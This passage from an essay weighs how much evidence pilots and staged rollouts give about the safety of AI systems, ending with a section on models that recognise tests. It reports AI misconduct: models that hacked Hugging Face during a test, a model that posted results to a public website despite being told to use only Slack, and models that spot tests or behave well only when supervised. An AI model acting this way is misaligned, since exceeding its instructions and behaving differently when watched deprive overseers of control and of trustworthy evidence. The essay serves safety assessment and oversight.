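The three rows that count only sites assume that each pilot is large enough to tell a good site from a bad one. The last row is an approximation, because it applies the rule of three to the effective sample size. One site could never support the claim in that row, because with ρ at 0.01 it provides no more information than 100 independent people would.

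The table also applies only if the sites are a random sample of those the claim covers, they all use the same version in the same way, and someone would notice the harm if it occurred. Their failures must also not share a cause. If 59 hospitals run one vendor's model, they count as one test of any flaw in the model itself, but still as 59 tests of anything that depends on the individual hospital.

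Few developers will pilot a system at 59 sites before they sell it. Knowledge of how the system can fail may reduce the number needed. One way to include this knowledge is to treat it as a number of good sites already tested. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure, before any pilot, that fewer than 1 site in 10 is bad. That belief is equivalent to evidence from about 29 good sites. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 20 is bad, the assessor then needs another 30 good sites instead of 59. (In Bayesian terms, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 29.) As with the driverless cars, the assessor has to justify the belief, and a developer's general optimism would not be enough.

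Such a belief is easier to justify about one kind of failure than about a whole system. In the Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for no more than 90 days. If a few lines of ordinary code enforce that limit, engineers can check the code once, and the result holds in every pharmacy that receives the same version. Whether the AI misreads a label probably depends more on the software and the photo than on the town, so it is reasonable to pool renewals from different places. But whether patients mention a fainting spell and whether a pharmacist questions the renewal may differ from place to place, so evidence about those has to come from more places.

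This can greatly reduce the amount of testing, because the developer needs many sites only for failures that depend on the site. But the reduction lasts only while the mechanism stays the same, and the mechanism changed when Cass upgraded Tessa.

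## Whether expanding in stages makes up for thin evidence

A developer that can't pilot a system at 59 sites before selling it can use a staged rollout, expanding in steps and checking the results of each step before starting the next. The argument for this is that nobody has to prove safety in advance if each step puts few people at risk and produces enough evidence to justify the next.

### How small steps limit harm

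Suppose a developer wants 100,000 patients to use its system. It could release the system to all of them at once, or it could start with 100 patients and expand to a total of 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, stopping for good after any step in which a patient is harmed. The table compares the two plans, assuming the developer notices every harm before the next step begins.

| True rate of harm | Patients harmed if all start at once | Patients harmed on average with four steps |
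|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.9 |

At a rate of 1 in 100, the first step harms one patient on average, and the rollout ends there 63% of the time. Otherwise it expands to the next 900 patients, and about nine of them are harmed before the developer stops. The rollout therefore harms about 4.3 patients on average (1 + 0.37 × 9).

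This is a strong argument, because the rollout ends sooner when the system is more dangerous, even if the developer doesn't know the true rate of harm. Smaller steps reduce the harm further. If each step doubled the total number of patients, a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would harm about 1.4 patients on average, though the developer would need ten steps after the first 100 patients instead of three.

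But a staged rollout of a dangerous system stops only after someone is harmed, so expanding in stages is suitable when a few failures are tolerable.

### From 250 patients to the next 1,000

Before each step, the developer would like to know the chance that it will pass without a failure. A Bayesian calculation gives an answer but needs a prior. A flat prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean exposures is 1 ÷ (n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean exposures is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m exposures will be clean after n clean ones:

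(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

The first two phases in Utah cover 250 patients and then 1,000. If the first 250 have no failures, the chance that the next 1,000 also have none is 251 ÷ 1,251, or 20%.

The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. With this prior, the chance is roughly √(n ÷ (n + m)), or 45%.

The two answers differ only because they start from different priors. Before any patient uses the system, the flat prior gives a 0.1% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. The 250 patients are too few to resolve this difference, because they would probably have no failures at any rate well below 1 in 250. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 78% chance of no failures in 250 patients. At that same rate, the next 1,000 patients would have a 63% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1% if the rate were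 1 in 100,000.

A cautious developer might want a 95% chance that the next step will be clean. After 250 clean patients, that step could include at most 13 more patients under the flat prior, or 27 under the Jeffreys prior.

Splitting the 1,000 patients into ten groups of 100 would only reduce the number of people using the system when the first failure occurred. The 20% and the 45% would stay the same.

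### Confidence bootstrapping

Both priors rule out a failure rate of exactly zero. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) instead start from an assessor's confidence that a system has no dangerous faults and will never fail. This confidence justifies a small amount of use. If the system operates without failure, confidence rises and justifies more use, a process they call confidence bootstrapping.

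Like the conservative method for driverless cars, theirs uses the prior that gives the least support to going ahead. Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the system never fails, and let the next stage be k times as long as all use so far. If the system does have a fault, let x be its chance of a clean record up to now. Then:

chance of a clean next stage = [P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x]

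The assessor uses the value of x that makes the result smallest. That value represents a fault rare enough to have gone unseen so far but frequent enough to threaten the next stage. With P at 92% and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.69, and the chance of a clean next stage is 95%. The table shows how much initial confidence the assessor needs to reach that 95%.

| Length of the next stage, compared with all use so far | Confidence needed beforehand that the system never fails |
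|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

In the bottom row, the clean record adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air."

After 250 patients without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident of no failures in the next 1,000 only if they started out about 91% sure that the system never fails. The same 250 patients can therefore support a 20%, 45% or 95% chance of a next stage without failures, depending on the assessor's assumptions.

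A belief of 91% might be reasonable for a self-driving crane in a factory with a simple, well-tested emergency brake. Bishop and colleagues don't expect that level of belief for cars that depend on machine learning and drive on public roads, so they recommend the method only for early testing of those cars. Even careful engineers can be too confident. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

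A clean record covers less time when the fleet is growing. With k at 5, one clean year supports five more if the fleet stays the same size, but only about 1.45 more (√6 − 1) if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, because the larger fleet uses up the permitted exposure faster. In one example, a company tests five vehicles for two years. The clean record supports another ten years if the fleet stays at five, but only about ten months if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month.

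By the same reasoning, if use doubles every month, a clean record is evidence of safety for only the next 2.6 months (log₂ 6), however long the system has been in service.

The method also has no way to continue after a failure, since one failure shows that the system isn't fault-free.

### Deploying on expected safety

Few AI developers can honestly claim that their system never fails. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose a weaker standard, under which a developer may deploy a car when its best estimate is that the car is safe enough, even if the uncertainty is so large that the car could be unacceptably dangerous. Before deployment, the developer must have tested as much as practicable, followed rigorous engineering practices and built a strong safety culture. Afterwards, it must use data from the road to reduce the uncertainty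 quickly.

They give an example of why so much uncertainty remains. Suppose a developer collects data from 100 million miles of driving. A kind of event that occurs on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 will be missing, and in service the car would encounter one of those 18 about every 5.4 million miles.

Koopman and Wagner want developers to investigate near misses and correct their causes without waiting for accidents. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so they can reduce uncertainty sooner. Koopman and Wagner apply the same conditions to a pilot, and think it also needs a reasonable expectation of safety before it starts. They reject the argument that a developer can set low standards at launch because later updates will fix the bugs.

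Koopman later criticized staged rollout more directly in *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture on testing safety-critical systems. He argued that expanding because testing has been accident-free exposes the public to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. The outline in *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) concludes that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will."

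He suggested basing each expansion on the safety case, the structured argument for why a system is safe, rather than on the distance driven. This seems better. If a safety case depends on nurses reading every alert within ten minutes, and the logs show that they often take an hour, the developer should stop expanding even if no patient has come to harm.

### Harms that nobody notices

The four-step plan held the average number of harmed patients to about four because the developer noticed every harm. If the developer notices only one harm in ten, the average rises to about 42 for systems that harm 1 patient in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

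Some harms also look like ordinary bad luck. Suppose a system raises the share of patients who have a heart attack from 1% to 1.1%. No single heart attack would give the developer a reason to stop, and a rollout to 100,000 patients would cause about 100 additional heart attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would have to compare about 163,000 patients who use the system with the same number who don't.

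A staged rollout can provide a comparison group, because the people waiting for a later stage don't have the system yet. For a fair comparison, the developer should choose the order at random, as in the Korean trial of a cardiac arrest alarm, where hospitals get the alarm in random order. Starting with volunteers or the best-prepared sites makes the comparison less fair.

Supervisors can also hide failures by correcting them, as physicians could in Utah's first phase. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem for a car's safety monitor. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, which they can do only if the log is detailed enough.

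### Harms that take months to appear

Suppose the use of a system doubles every month, and its harm takes three months to appear. Total use was half as large a month ago, a quarter as large two months ago and an eighth as large three months ago. So only an eighth of all exposures are old enough to have revealed any harm. In general:

share old enough = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

If 8,000 patients have used the system and none seems to have come to harm, only 1,000 of them count as evidence, because harm to the other 7,000 may not have appeared yet. The upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore 0.3%, not the 0.04% that counting all 8,000 would give. If the system is harmful, then for each case that has appeared, about seven more will appear later among people who have already used it.

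Slower growth gives delayed harms more time to appear before most of the use has happened. If a harm takes three months to appear, half of all exposures are old enough to reveal it when use doubles every three months, compared with three quarters after a year of constant use. A developer that suspects a delay could therefore limit growth to one doubling per delay period.

With monthly doubling, the delay also prevents confidence bootstrapping from working, because the 2.6 months that a clean record supports would end before the first harm from the latest users appeared.

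Organizations can also be slow to find problems that have already occurred. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that for months OpenAI trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. If a problem goes unnoticed for several stages of an expansion, the reviews after those stages can't stop the expansion over it.

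### Harms that a rollback can't undo

A developer can usually switch off a bad version of a chatbot within a day, as OpenAI did with its flattering ChatGPT update. Switching it off prevents new harm but doesn't undo earlier harm. It may also leave users with nothing to return to, for example if a charity has closed the telephone helpline that its chatbot replaced. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies.

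The harm a single failure can do matters even more. In the four-step plan, a dangerous system causes about four failures on average before the developer stops. That may be acceptable if each failure only sends someone to the doctor needlessly. But if one failure could disable a regional power grid, even the first step is too dangerous, however few people take part. The developer then needs evidence of safety before anyone uses the system, which staging was supposed to make unnecessary.

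### Failures that reach everyone together

Expanding in small steps limits harm only if failures happen to users one by one. Some failures affect all current users at once, such as a faulty database update, an outage, or a trick for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards that spreads online. The number of users who have had no problems so far is poor evidence that the system is safe from such failures, because a single event could affect them all.

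For such failures, it makes more sense to count months than users. If a system runs for 12 months without one, the 95% upper bound on the monthly chance of one is 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). This bound is the same for a thousand users as for a million, but a failure would harm many more people at a million.

Stages can also be so similar that later ones add little evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor suspects that test results are correlated, more tests without failures can eventually reduce the justified confidence in the software's reliability, unless the assessor allows that the software may have no faults. A very long run without failures may mean that the tests keep repeating the same conditions rather than that failures are rare.

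Developers can also reduce the danger by staging updates. If a company gives each new version to 1% of users first, a fault in that version can initially reach only those users. But this doesn't help if the fault is in a shared database or was already in every version.

### Changes from one stage to the next

A stage that goes well is evidence about the next one only if the system and its users stay much the same, and often they don't. In Utah, the second phase removes the physician's check before a prescription goes out, so the two phases test different arrangements.

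Bishop and colleagues point out that a record from summer driving can't support a prediction about winter. They accept evidence from an older version of a system if the developer can convincingly show that the change did not make the system less safe. This is easier to show for a correction to a few lines of code than for a newly trained model, whose behavior may change in ways nobody intended.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses an example to show that old evidence helps only up to a point. An assessor of a driverless vehicle has 200 clean driving scenarios from a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from an older setting raises confidence in the vehicle from 84% to 90%, but adding more from the older setting barely raises it further. As with the driverless car that moves from city A to city B, the limit depends on what the assessor believed about the two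 settings beforehand.

A clean record can lead people to change how they use a system. Denney and Pai (2024) call this practical drift in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. In their example, software steers an aircraft along a runway, and a backup takes over if the aircraft strays too far from the centerline. To free the runway sooner, operators might let the aircraft stray a little further before the backup steps in. If nothing goes wrong, they might relax another safeguard. The system looks safer with each month that passes without an incident, even though the margin for error is shrinking.

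Automation bias could likewise grow as a physician approves one good AI prescription after another. To detect the drift, Denney and Pai recommend measuring the safeguards, for instance by counting how often a backup fails to take over when it should. A clinic could do this by occasionally giving reviewers a test case with a known error.

### Gradual release at AI companies

These premises are less likely to hold for general-purpose models, which people use for almost anything and companies replace often. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company releases such models gradually to learn about safety and misuse from real use, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from the technology. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

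The policy depends on a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, to arrive in a single leap. Experience with weaker systems would then be of limited use, and in 2019 the company at first withheld GPT-2 out of caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so that problems with one help it prepare for the next. But it cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

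Fortune (2025) quotes the AI governance researcher Robert Trager, who said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He objected that OpenAI may not fit this pattern, because some of its new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. His objection applies most strongly to models with new abilities, since those can fail in ways that no earlier model could.

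OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a rollout in which staging worked well. OpenAI first gave a model that could work alone for very long periods only to some of its own staff, under monitoring. The model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but it also posted them on a public website.

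OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows each session as a whole and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

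Expanding in stages suited these failures because they were frequent enough for a small group to encounter, they left traces in the logs, and the company could stop the model. But OpenAI could not fully undo the public post. Although it withdrew the post quickly, other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own work. That did little harm here, but leaked medical records would have been just as impossible to take back. OpenAI also does not report how many sessions have run since it restored access, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

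*Staged release*, an essay on what AI companies should do to prevent misuse, argues that gradual release matters most for companies that are bad at assessing risks beforehand and at preventing misuse afterwards. However, a company that monitors its models poorly has the most to gain from small steps but is also the least likely to notice the failures that should stop it from expanding.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

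In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a stage to its internal use of new models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes these terms. This was the company's own first step toward a slowdown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would include limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

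It makes sense to treat using a model to help design or train its successor as a separate stage, because the model's flaws may carry over, and withdrawing the model would then no longer remove them. Waiting before this stage gives staff time to look for flaws.

Two weeks is long enough to find frequent failures. If Anthropic ran 10,000 monitored sessions a day and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 47,000 sessions. But the bound covers only failures someone can recognize within two weeks. A subtle error in research might not become apparent until the next model is finished.

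Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the period. Häggström considers the company's offer hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, the waits would add only 84 days.

Lifland (2026) is more positive in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he also wants longer waits. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Waits of 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept them up throughout. He also sees value in practicing the technique.

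These estimates concern how much time the waits would gain. Whether that time makes the next stage safer depends on what Anthropic checks while it waits and whether it would wait longer after a bad result. The company has shown that it is willing to delay a model, since Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it postponed training to improve security and alignment.

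### Models that recognize tests

Staging has a further problem if a model can tell when it is being tested. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 could usually tell traditional tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, a supervised stage without incidents may reveal little about how the model will behave unsupervised.

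Suppose an assessor starts with these beliefs about a new model:

| Possibility | Probability before the rollout |
|---|---|
| It behaves safely everywhere | 80% |
| It often misbehaves everywhere | 10% |
| It misbehaves only when it detects no supervision | 10% |

A long supervised stage without misbehavior practically rules out a model that often misbehaves everywhere. The assessor's confidence that the model is safe everywhere then rises to 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. More supervised use can't raise that confidence further, because a model that misbehaves only when it detects no supervision would have the same record as a safe one.

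A driverless car may do worse in a new city because the roads are different, and engineers can study those differences. But an AI model that behaves differently when supervised could do worse after a stage that changes only how closely people watch it, and the purpose of a later stage is often to remove supervision.

Developers can weaken this effect by making the supervised and unsupervised stages look alike, much as OpenAI's replays of real conversations made its tests harder to recognize. A company can also review a random sample of real sessions afterwards, with no sign during a session that someone will read it. If the model can't distinguish the sampled sessions from the others, its behavior in them should be representative. But this review can't prevent harm in the sessions it covers, so the company has to limit what the model can do until reviewers have read enough sessions.

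### Which harms staging can contain

Staging works best for failures that are fairly frequent, become visible within days, and affect one user at a time. With such failures, a developer can begin with thin evidence as long as it looks for failures and stops when it finds them. For example, if Doctronic's AI sometimes misreads the dose on a pill bottle, pharmacists and physicians can catch the error soon afterward, and a few hundred renewals should be enough to show whether such errors are common.

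The same AI might renew a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, and that renewal can cause a hemorrhage weeks later. Adding a phase would do little to reveal this harm, because some patients on blood thinners bleed even with the best care. The state would need hospital records for Doctronic's users and a comparison group, and would need to wait for those records before enrolling many more people.

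Expanding in stages cannot make a system acceptable if its first serious failure would be a catastrophe, or if it behaves well only under supervision. Evidence against those dangers has to come from something other than a longer record without incidents. Engineers can limit what the system can do and verify that the limit works, and outside testers can try to provoke the failure in a setting where it can't hurt anyone.
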